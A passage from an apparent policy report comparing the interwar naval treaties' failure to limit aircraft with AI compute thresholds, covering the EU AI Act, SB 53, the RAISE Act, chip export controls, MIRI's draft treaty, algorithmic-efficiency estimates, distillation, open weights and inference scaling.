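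The EU AI Act's *Article 51* sets its main threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model above this level has "high impact capabilities" and so poses a systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission and must assess and reduce the risks. The Commission's *General FAQ* also gives a lower marker of 10^23 FLOP, which helps to identify which models count as general-purpose.

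The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms. It can demand access to a model, fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or have a model withdrawn. The EU postponed other parts of the Act this year, but the National Law Review reports that the duties for the largest models stayed on schedule.

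California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European one. Developers whose models exceed it must publish a report on each new model, and those with annual revenue of more than $500 million must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, uses the same threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. None of the three laws stops a developer from training a larger model.

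One problem with a fixed threshold is that, as developers spend more on training, it covers more and more models, including some that are no longer remarkable. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the European threshold within months. The research group Epoch AI projected that the number of models above 10^26 FLOP would grow from a few in 2025 to more than 200 by 2030.

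Better software causes the opposite problem by letting a capable model stay below the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Its much rougher guess for OpenAI's o1, which performed similarly on some tests, is 4 × 10^25. If both figures are right, o1 was above the European threshold and R1 was below it. GPT-5 also used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, because OpenAI put more effort into the later training of a smaller model. The European think tank CERRE (2025) warned that the thresholds might quickly become a poor proxy for risk.

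The EU's legislators expected this. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary, such as in response to "algorithmic improvements" or more efficient hardware. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if the model has equivalent capabilities. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposed regular reviews by regulators and expert groups. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review among the Commission's priorities for that year, but in April Bertuzzi found that the Commission had not committed to a new figure.

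### Controls on who may buy chips

Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export the most powerful AI chips to China. The rules rate each chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. Any chip rated 4,800 or higher is controlled. Nvidia's H200, introduced in 2024, is rated at about 15,800.

Washington has changed the rules several times. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licences for chips in the H200's class case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The new rule limits the chips by performance and volume. China may receive at most half as much of a given product as American customers do.

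These controls set both a qualitative and a quantitative limit, but only for buyers in certain countries. American companies can install as many chips as they can afford. The controls are therefore closer to a partial embargo than to a treaty under which every party accepts a ceiling. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that Chinese developers can still rent chips abroad through cloud services, obtain smuggled ones or buy from Chinese manufacturers.

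### Proposals for a cap

The most detailed proposal for a true cap is a draft international agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. MIRI is an American non-profit whose researchers believe that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. The draft would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold, and inspectors would monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Anyone who owned more than a handful of advanced chips would have to keep them in registered facilities. The United States and China would lead the coalition.

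The draft also covers software. It would prohibit research that makes AI training much more efficient and let the parties lower the ceiling as methods improve.

No government has taken up the proposal. Finland and Norway are leading an initiative, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The body would not cap anything. The EU supports the initiative, while the American government opposes international regulation.

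### How fast algorithmic efficiency has risen

*Algorithmic efficiency* measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of AI performance. It rises as researchers find better methods and prepare better training data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) is the usual starting point for estimating how fast. It fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, and found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Efficiency therefore grew by a factor of about 2.7 a year, which later writers usually round to three, with an interval of about 1.8 to 6.3.

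The estimate depends on strong assumptions. The economist Parker Whitfill objected to one of them, that all developers at a given date have equally good software. If the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, the model may attribute some of the benefit of scale to the passage of time. Whitfill thought the true rate of improvement could be up to nine times slower.

Ho and colleagues also assumed that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. They tested whether the proportion changes with scale and found little sign of this in their data. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the assumption directly by training small models with old and new methods. Most of the changes they tried saved less than half the compute. All the changes together made training 7.9 times as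 efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

They found a much larger effect when they compared the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced after 2017. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It was about 8 times as efficient at an easy target, 29 times at a harder one, and by extrapolation 77 times at the compute levels of 2017. For the compute levels of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed the total gain since 2012 as follows:

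352 (LSTM to early Transformer) × 3.7 (better balance of model size and data) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

This is a gain of about 2.1 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes that depend on size account for 88 per cent of the gain. A developer who had stayed at 10^16 FLOP would have seen a gain of only about 20 times over roughly the same period. The estimate's weak point is that it extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude of compute from experiments in which the largest Transformer had 29 million parameters.

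Better data also explains part of the progress. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026), Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author trained small models using different combinations of methods and public data sets dating from 2019 to 2025. Newer data alone made training 12 times as efficient, and newer methods alone made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they made it about 15 times as efficient over the six years, or 1.57 times per year. This estimate is probably too low for the largest models, because the experiments stopped at 10^19 FLOP and left out the later stages of training.

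Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied what separates the best models from the rest in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They used 809 models released between 2022 and 2025, according to MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026). In their data, training compute at the frontier grew by a factor of almost 5,000, while methods shared across the industry made compute only 7.5 times as efficient. But some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability, so an industry average does not reflect the large differences between developers.

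Other estimates are much higher. Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 study, reviewed the literature in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He estimated about 10 times a year for all stages of training, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure was between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* found that the compute needed to match an earlier model fell by a factor of about 16 a year using one method of averaging and 60 using another.

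Researchers disagree about whether the moderate estimates confirm one another. *The Price of Progress* (2025) used falling prices to estimate that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about threefold a year, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the similar rates for training and running models as confirming each other and pools them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay, argues that the match is a coincidence, because the price figures mostly reflect small models that learned from larger ones. This objection has merit, since copying an existing ability more cheaply is different from finding a cheaper way to reach a new one.

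### What a fixed cap would allow

*Effective compute* is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a chosen base year. If a treaty fixes physical compute at C and efficiency rises by a factor of g each year, then after t years:

effective compute = C × g^t

Effective compute grows tenfold in log 10 ÷ log g years, where g is the factor by which efficiency grows each year. If efficiency triples every year, this takes 1 ÷ 0.477, or about 2.1 years. After that time, a developer limited to 10^24 FLOP could train a model as good as one that would have needed 10^25 FLOP when the cap began. After 4.2 years, it could match one that would have needed 10^26 FLOP.

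| Gain per year | Estimate | Time to a tenfold gain | Gain after three years | Yearly cut in the cap to offset it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | Dwarkesh Podcast, small models | 5.1 years | 3.9× | 36% |
| 2.1× | Gundlach and colleagues | 3.1 years | 9.3× | 52% |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, rounded | 2.1 years | 27× | 67% |
| 10× | Epoch AI, best guess | 1 year | 1,000× | 90% |
| 60× | MIRI, fast case | 7 months | 216,000× | 98% |

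Even on the slowest estimate, a fixed cap would allow almost ten times as much effective compute after five years. On the middle estimate, governments would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year to hold effective compute steady.

The fastest rate, MIRI's, is the least relevant to a cap because it measures how little compute followers need to match a capability that another developer has already reached. Part of their saving comes from copying the outputs of a larger model, which Epoch AI notes does not help anyone go beyond the best model yet trained. If a treaty held every developer to the same ceiling, they would need new methods to go further.

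The calculation also assumes that efficiency would keep rising at the same rate under a cap. It might not if Gundlach and colleagues are right that much of the measured progress came from using the Transformer at ever larger scale, because a cap would end that growth in scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms add nothing once there is too little training compute to exploit them. New algorithms would then bring no gains until the cap was raised.

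Researchers also need compute to find new methods. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and test. Some of them barely helped small models or even made them worse. A cap on the compute used in each training run would make such methods harder to discover. But it would not limit the total compute used for smaller experiments, and experiments already use most of the compute at AI companies.

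The effect of better software also depends on the level of the cap. At 10^16 FLOP, the Transformer was a modest improvement on the LSTM. At 10^22 it was an enormous one, and a developer capped at that level would have gained all of it at once by switching designs. MIRI's proposed ceiling is a hundred times higher. Under a cap at that level, progress might come in occasional jumps, which would be harder for a treaty to allow for than a steady yearly rate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates by its main method that software efficiency grows about sixfold a year, also warns that gains may differ between small and large training budgets.

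The tripling rate is therefore a reasonable planning figure, but nobody has observed how fast software would improve under a cap. Improvement could be much slower than that if scale drives most progress, or faster if developers who could no longer buy more compute put their money and best researchers into efficiency.

### Inference, distillation and open weights

*Inference compute* is the compute used to run a trained model. A limit on training does not restrict it. Since late 2024 developers have trained "reasoning" models to work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this improved models as much as a tenfold increase in ordinary training compute would, but made them cost much more to run. Each further improvement of the same size usually requires several times as much inference compute. Still, a company with a large data centre could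 get better answers from a model trained under the limit by letting it work for longer or by running many copies.

A limit on chips would restrict inference as well as training, but it would erode in the same way. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Publications* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while the underlying compute grew only 2.6 times. Each unit of compute therefore supported almost 1.8 times as much work by agents as a year earlier.

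*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, usually larger one. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the abilities of Google's BERT model with about 3 per cent of its training compute. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into several smaller ones. Their scores on a mathematics test (MATH) and a test of graduate-level science (GPQA), given in *Keeping up with the GPTs*, show both the value of the method and its limits.

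| Model | Active parameters | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's ability in mathematics but less than half of its score in science. Epoch AI concludes that distillation can probably reduce the compute needed severalfold across a broad range of tasks, and by much more on narrow ones.

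Distillation weakens a compute threshold because the usual count includes only the compute that went into the smaller model. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this by also covering models distilled from a frontier model, if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Developers have already trained many models above 10^24 FLOP, and under an international cap these models could serve as teachers for years unless the treaty restricted access to them.

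*Open weights* are the numerical values of a trained model that its developer has published for anyone to download. Users can run the model, or train it further for a small fraction of the original cost, without coming near any threshold. The developer cannot recall the copies. The EU's duties for models with systemic risk cover open models too, but they fall on the company that releases the model.

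Open models are only months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a finding from May that they had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. The true lag may be longer. The LessWrong forum analysis *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones that developers cannot train for, and found that the public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* argues that the gap widens whenever a leading company makes a breakthrough and closes as others copy it. On any of these accounts, a rule that applied only to the leading closed models would give governments months, rather than years, before people could download models with similar abilities.

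### China's smaller supply of hardware

Chinese developers have had to work with much less hardware than American ones. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two leading Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Yet Epoch AI finds that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by only seven months on average, and by between four and fourteen months overall.

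In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled the leading American models on key tests, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). In Moonshot's own published results on 35 tests, Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

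When the frontier moves this fast, even a large hardware gap should produce only a short lag, so a short lag does not show that software has made hardware unimportant. The compute used for notable models has grown about 4.1 times a year. If efficiency triples as well, effective compute at the frontier grows about twelvefold a year. A developer with equally good methods and a tenth of the compute would then be about eleven months behind. A seven-month lag corresponds to a roughly fourfold gap in effective compute. If Chinese developers had a tenth of the compute, they would have had to make up only a little more than a factor of two through better methods, distillation or hardware that outsiders have not counted.

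Distillation could supply much of that. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) this way. About 4 billion are enough to distil R1.

China's experience is also an imperfect guide to how a cap would work. Export controls have slowed the growth of China's computing power but have not capped it, and Moonshot still trained the largest open-weight model yet released. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, has said the gap with the United States may actually be widening. Chinese developers have also had American models to copy and learn from throughout. Under a cap that applied to everyone, no country could lawfully train the larger models that have let others catch up with fewer resources.

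## Whether AI governance repeats the omission of aircraft

The comparison rests on the argument that governments limit the part of a technology they can count, while the part they leave out improves faster. The limit therefore restrains less every year, even if everyone obeys it. The naval treaties counted ships but left out aircraft, much as AI rules count chips and training compute but leave out most software.

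### Who has made the comparison

Few writers on AI discuss the naval treaties, and those who do mostly draw lessons that don't concern aircraft. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft treaty in full. It cites the Washington treaty, which made its parties scrap dozens of capital ships, as a precedent for setting a limit below what the parties already have. It also cites the treaty's lists of ships as a precedent for registers of chips.

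*AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, treats the naval treaty as a warning. It argues that the treaty favoured the country most willing to abandon it, because Japan left the system in 1934 after the other navies had planned around the limits. This overstates the other navies' disadvantage, because Japan's notice ended the treaty for all five powers. The commentary also states that AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage", because a model's parameter count does not track its ability. That is largely true, but the laws count training compute instead.

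Breaking Defense (2023) compares military AI with interwar carrier aviation to draw a lesson about how armed forces innovate. *Five Arms Control Lessons* (Costlow 2022) and *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer 2023) apply lessons from the Washington treaty to today's nuclear powers.

People who write about AI treaties usually compare them to nuclear arms control rather than naval treaties. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) studies how inspectors checked nuclear agreements. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has an appendix on the analogy between compute and uranium, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends that governments treat advanced chips as they treat enriched uranium. The nuclear analogy works well for tracking a scarce material through a few factories. It works less well than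 the naval one for change over time, because the compute needed for a given AI capability can fall by two-thirds in a year, while the uranium needed for a bomb does not.

### How well the premises hold

Governments chose compute largely because they can count it. Heim and Koessler (2024) defend this choice most fully in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Training compute is easy to calculate, developers can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud provider can confirm it without seeing the model. It also rises with cost, so a threshold spares small companies. They add that compute roughly tracks risk, because more compute lowers a model's error, lower error usually brings more ability, and more ability usually brings more danger. None of these links is reliable, so they call compute "a very crude proxy".

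Mertens and colleagues found that training compute at the frontier, which governments count, has grown far more than shared software methods have improved. Software would advance faster than compute only if a cap stopped compute from growing.

Whether a limit becomes less effective over time depends on its purpose. A cap on training compute would allow models to become more capable each year. A threshold that triggers duties can miss capable models, but it also covers a growing number of ordinary ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26 FLOP.

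### The Washington reasons applied to AI

The experts of 1921 gave four reasons for not limiting aircraft. The table shows how far each would apply to a limit on algorithms, model weights or chips.

| Reason | Algorithms | Model weights | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| No basis for national shares | Hardly | Partly | Only for national totals |
| No sound technical measure | Yes | Mostly | Hardly |
| Hard to enforce | Yes | Yes | Only for small clusters |
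| Tied to civil industry | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A ceiling on each training run avoids the problem of national shares. Like the 35,000-ton limit on a battleship, it sets the same maximum size for every country, and countries don't have to agree on how many each may have. Limits on national totals would bring the problem back. The draft treaty lets its governing council limit the yearly production of AI chips, and the parties would then have to divide the chips among themselves.

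Existing models would also cause disputes. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. The draft would let their owners keep them but limit further training of each to 10^23 FLOP. The leading countries would therefore start with an advantage, as France would have if the powers had frozen their air forces at existing strength. Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would still lose its technological lead.

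Algorithms have no standard unit of measurement. Researchers' estimates of how fast algorithms improve differ by more than a factor of ten, so no inspector could rate a single method. A model's weights are easy to count, but the count is hard to interpret. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker 2024) points out that Falcon, a model with 180 billion parameters, did worse than a Llama model with 8 billion. Capping parameters would be about as useful as capping the number of aircraft without regard to their size or speed.

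Training compute is a better measure, but regulators still have to decide what to include. Heim and Koessler would count only *pre-training*, the first and largest stage, because later adjustments usually added only about 1 per cent to the compute used. But those adjustments could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in pre-training compute would. The EU's law counts the compute used for them and for generating artificial training data. The 1 per cent figure dates from 2024 and is probably too low now that developers use much more compute in the later stages.

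*Enforcement.* Large data centres, like battleships, are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find one with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and think one with fewer than 100 would be difficult to find. A model's weights are much easier to hide. Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that the weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government that deleted every copy of a dangerous model might therefore be unable to prove it.

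The experts' main objection to limiting aircraft concerned civil industry, and it applies at least as strongly to AI. Airlines were tiny in 1921, so the objection was mostly a forecast, whereas most AI work is already civilian. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) concluded that broad bans were unlikely to succeed because AI has so many uses. The draft treaty tries to avoid this problem by letting its technical body approve exceptions for medicine, self-driving cars and other specific uses. Someone would then have to distinguish a medical model from a general one, much as the Allies had to distinguish German airliners from bombers.

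### Chips as hulls and as aircraft

The comparison pairs chips with ships, but chips are in some ways more like aircraft because they are hard to separate from civilian products, whereas carriers had no civilian equivalent. Manufacturers designed graphics chips for video games and films, and researchers began using them to train neural networks in the 2000s. Scher and colleagues find no clear line between AI chips and others, so their draft covers any cluster that has enough computing power and that its owner could configure for AI.

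Chips also improve quickly and have a working life of only a few years, compared with 20 for a carrier under the treaty. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. A limit on the number of chips would therefore have the same flaw as a limit on the number of aircraft, since each replacement could do more than the last.

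Regulators have partly solved the problem of differing chip speeds by counting operations instead of chips. A training threshold set in operations stays the same however fast the hardware is, and the draft treaty uses each chip's speed to convert it into an equivalent number of H100s. The League's experts wanted to do something similar with horsepower but could not agree on how to measure it. Operations per second are easier to define, but they leave out memory and the speed of the connections between chips.

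Chips resemble warships most in how difficult they are to make. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest features. By contrast, France could build hundreds of aircraft a month in ordinary factories. No country could secretly build an advanced chip industry nearly that fast, though China already makes some AI chips of its own. These limits on production are the strongest practical argument for regulating hardware, and the argument would weaken if production spread.

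### The case that compute thresholds are failing

Hooker calls the present thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Better data and training methods let small models outperform large ones, and researchers have been poor at predicting which abilities will appear at a given scale. Hooker also objects that no government has justified its choice of 10^25 or 10^26, and that known harms, such as leaking private data, appear in models far below either threshold.

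This is a persuasive objection to using a threshold as a measure of danger, but a less persuasive one to using it only to decide which companies must test their models and report the results. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article from the GPT-4 period, replied that the leading language models had consistently been those with the most training compute. GPT-5 has since broken that pattern, as it used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

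Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, makes a different objection, that extra inference compute can make up for a lack of training compute. Ord suggests a rule of thumb, in which each order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of training compute + 0.7 × orders of extra inference compute

If a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP and then runs it with 10,000 times the usual inference compute, the model performs roughly like one trained with 10^27 FLOP, since 24 + (0.7 × 4) = 26.8. The model would need only about 27 times the usual inference compute to match one trained at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

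In practice, the gains from extra inference are largest for mathematics, programming and other tasks where a program can check the answer, and many methods stop helping after a point. Extra inference also costs money for every answer. A company that used 27 times the compute per answer could give only one twenty-seventh as many answers with the same chips.

Developers can also use extra inference to improve a model permanently, by letting it work through problems at length, training a new version to reach the same answers directly, and repeating the process. In 2017 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved this way over 40 days of games against itself. By the end it could play at about a professional's level without searching ahead. Ord thinks language models might improve similarly but is unsure how far. A cap would therefore need to count the compute used to make training data, as the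 EU's law does.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also lists fine-tuning and distillation among the techniques that weaken thresholds. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) concludes that researchers could keep improving models even if the world's supply of compute suddenly stopped growing. These are all forms of substitution, which the experts of 1921 expected from governments that could choose between ships and aircraft.

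### The case that software depends on hardware

The limits on carriers restrained only the aircraft that needed a deck. A Japanese bomber based at Saigon, for example, used none of the navy's carrier tonnage. Every AI model, however, needs chips to train and to run, so a limit on all chips would restrain all of AI.

AI depends much less on large numbers of chips once a model has been trained. According to Barnett's *The Closing Window*, a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The draft treaty exempts clusters of up to 16 H100s, which together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold one of the best open models. A trained model on a small cluster is AI's closest equivalent to a land-based bomber, although it still depends on an earlier training run. Small clusters would be less useful if the best answers required so much inference that they again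 needed many chips.

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of rising efficiency. The *access effect* is that more people can afford a given level of performance. Training a program to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The *performance effect* is that everyone gets better performance from the same budget, including the companies with the most compute. Those companies therefore tend to reach new abilities first, so dangerous abilities should appear in their models before spreading more widely.

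For a rule that triggers duties, this is a good reason to watch the largest developers. It gives governments some warning, though perhaps only months if rivals copy quickly. It does not help a cap in the same way, because if nobody could train above 10^24 FLOP, the largest companies could not use their extra compute to stay ahead in training, and others would catch up once they reached the cap.

### Whether a cap would slow research

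Researchers also use compute to find better algorithms, so a cap on hardware might slow software progress. A limit on carriers could not have slowed work on aircraft engines in this way. Gundlach and colleagues think the slowdown in software could be substantial, since many methods show their value only at large scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests instead that researchers may have found such methods because they were building large models, and that under a cap they might look for methods that suit small ones.

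*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used in the papers that introduced 36 methods found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the methods would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to eight H100s, or to the total compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. Nine needed almost no compute because they were faster ways to do the same calculation.

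The estimate probably understates how much compute research needs, because it leaves out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and everything that closed laboratories kept secret. Among methods that needed substantial compute, the amount needed also grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year. At that rate, a typical method in this group would need 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and a cap at that level would begin to restrict research.

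The two findings are compatible. The experiments that introduced the Transformer used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, but its advantage over the older design grew with scale. A strict cap might let researchers invent such a method but keep them from learning how good it was. MIRI's ceiling is 25,000 times the compute used in those experiments, so it would leave plenty of room for testing.

### Revising the threshold

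*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) argues that any threshold needs a mechanism for updating it. It is hard to know whether to raise or lower it. Heim and Koessler point out that better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because models then need less compute to reach the same ability. But better algorithms are also a reason to raise it, because more small companies and universities will be training models of that ability, and regulators cannot supervise them all. Governments might also raise it if they learn that models of a certain size are harmless, or if they get better at coping with the dangers.

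Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that adjusts automatically to cover a set percentage of each year's models. This would keep the regulator's workload manageable. But the rule would select models by rank, so it would still cover only the top few even if most new models became dangerous.

The naval treaty's Article XXI provided for a review after eight years, which would be far too long to wait to review a cap on training compute. If efficiency triples annually, a fixed cap would allow about 6,600 times as much effective compute after eight years. By comparison, the striking power of a 20,000-ton carrier, measured roughly as weapon weight multiplied by range, grew about sixfold in nineteen years. The two figures measure different things, and 6,600 times the effective compute does not mean 6,600 times the danger.

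The draft treaty would allow much quicker changes. The head of its technical body could lower the ceiling at once if delay would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the governing council approved it, and the United States and China, its first members, would each have a veto. Under Article XXI, all five governments had to consent to any amendment. Under either treaty, a country that had gained from better technology could block a permanent change. The European Commission can change its own threshold without asking a foreign government, but its rule binds only companies that do business in the EU.

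A treaty could instead schedule reductions in advance, which would take effect unless a government objected, but the limits would soon become hard to enforce. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, cut by two-thirds each year, would fall to about 4 × 10^21 after five years, and sixteen H100s could do that much training in three days. The exemption for small clusters would fail even sooner, since after two and a half years one H100 could do the work that had needed sixteen. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise warns that inspectors would have to monitor more and more of the world's compute. The Washington treaty had a similar gap for carriers of 10,000 tons or less, but the powers could close it in 1930 by adding a few small ships to the count, whereas AI inspectors might eventually have to count home computers.

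### Testing what models can do

Regulators could also regulate models by their abilities, regardless of how much compute went into them. Heim and Koessler recommend using compute to decide which models to test, and using the test results to decide which precautions to require. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly treats the two kinds of threshold as complements. Hooker proposes combining several measures into a risk index.

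The main objection to limiting a model's abilities directly is timing. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer such limits, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. By the time a test finds a dangerous ability, the weights exist and someone can copy them. Developers could also adjust a model to score below the limit on a particular test, which is easier than hiding a large training run.

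Governments would also have to agree on what to test for. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that there are no universally accepted definitions of prohibited abilities, and sees compute as something governments can measure and verify in the meantime. The delegates at Geneva had the same trouble in 1932, when they tried to decide which aircraft were the most offensive. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that compute and cost may be the only workable measures until governments have agencies that can evaluate models well. It also argues that a mistake does little harm if a threshold only makes developers register a model. This is a good defence of most current laws, but not of a cap.

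### Limiting how models run

*Beyond Training* (2026) finds growing support for rules on inference, with training thresholds kept as a first screen. Ord explains that such rules would be harder to write because an inference threshold would depend on how someone used a model, whereas a training threshold identifies the dangerous model itself. The same weights could fall below the limit when used on a simple question and above it when used on a hard one.

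Ord considers a compromise that would cover every model above 10^26 FLOP and any model above 10^24 FLOP trained to benefit from long reasoning. But developers now train most leading models this way, so the rule would come close to a general threshold of 10^24 FLOP.

The draft treaty would let companies keep running existing models, on the grounds that the models of mid-2025 could not do much dangerous research. That assumption weakens as models improve. To stop companies from secretly using the chips that run these models for training, inspectors could require slow connections between the chips. With the methods of 2025, chips connected this way can run a model but cannot easily train one. The Allies' rules for German aircraft also relied on a physical difference between permitted and forbidden uses, and they needed revision within three years. Better methods for training across distant clusters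 could make a rule requiring slow connections outdated too.

### Limiting research on algorithms

Only limits on research would directly address the progress that limits on compute don't count. Scher and colleagues argue that research limits are necessary because AI improves through both compute and algorithms, so a treaty that restricted only one would leave the other unrestricted. Their draft would restrict both research that makes training more efficient and the design of better AI chips. The naval equivalent would have been a ban on developing better aircraft and engines.

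To enforce this, the technical body would keep a list of approved methods. Inspectors would check the code of any training run above 10^22 FLOP and reject it if it used any other method. This could miss important research below that level. The original Transformer experiments used about 250 times less compute, so nobody would have had to report them.

The draft therefore relies on watching people as well. It estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps a few hundred of them critical. Governments would track where they work, interview them and protect whistleblowers. Italy's 1921 proposal to limit air forces by counting pilots had the same advantage, because skilled people are harder to produce than machines. But a small group could work on new methods with ordinary computers, and tens of millions of people may have basic AI skills. If AI systems did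 the research themselves, tracking human researchers would achieve much less.

Restricting research also raises legal objections. Since 1946, American law has treated some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped the main test case in 1979. The draft calls restricting research "normally a bad idea" and proposes it reluctantly. Barnett, a co-author, classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, so limits adopted late would leave earlier discoveries in use.

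Unlike Germany after the First World War, the United States and China would have to accept limits on AI voluntarily. Both have staked far more on the AI industry than any country had staked on aviation in 1921.
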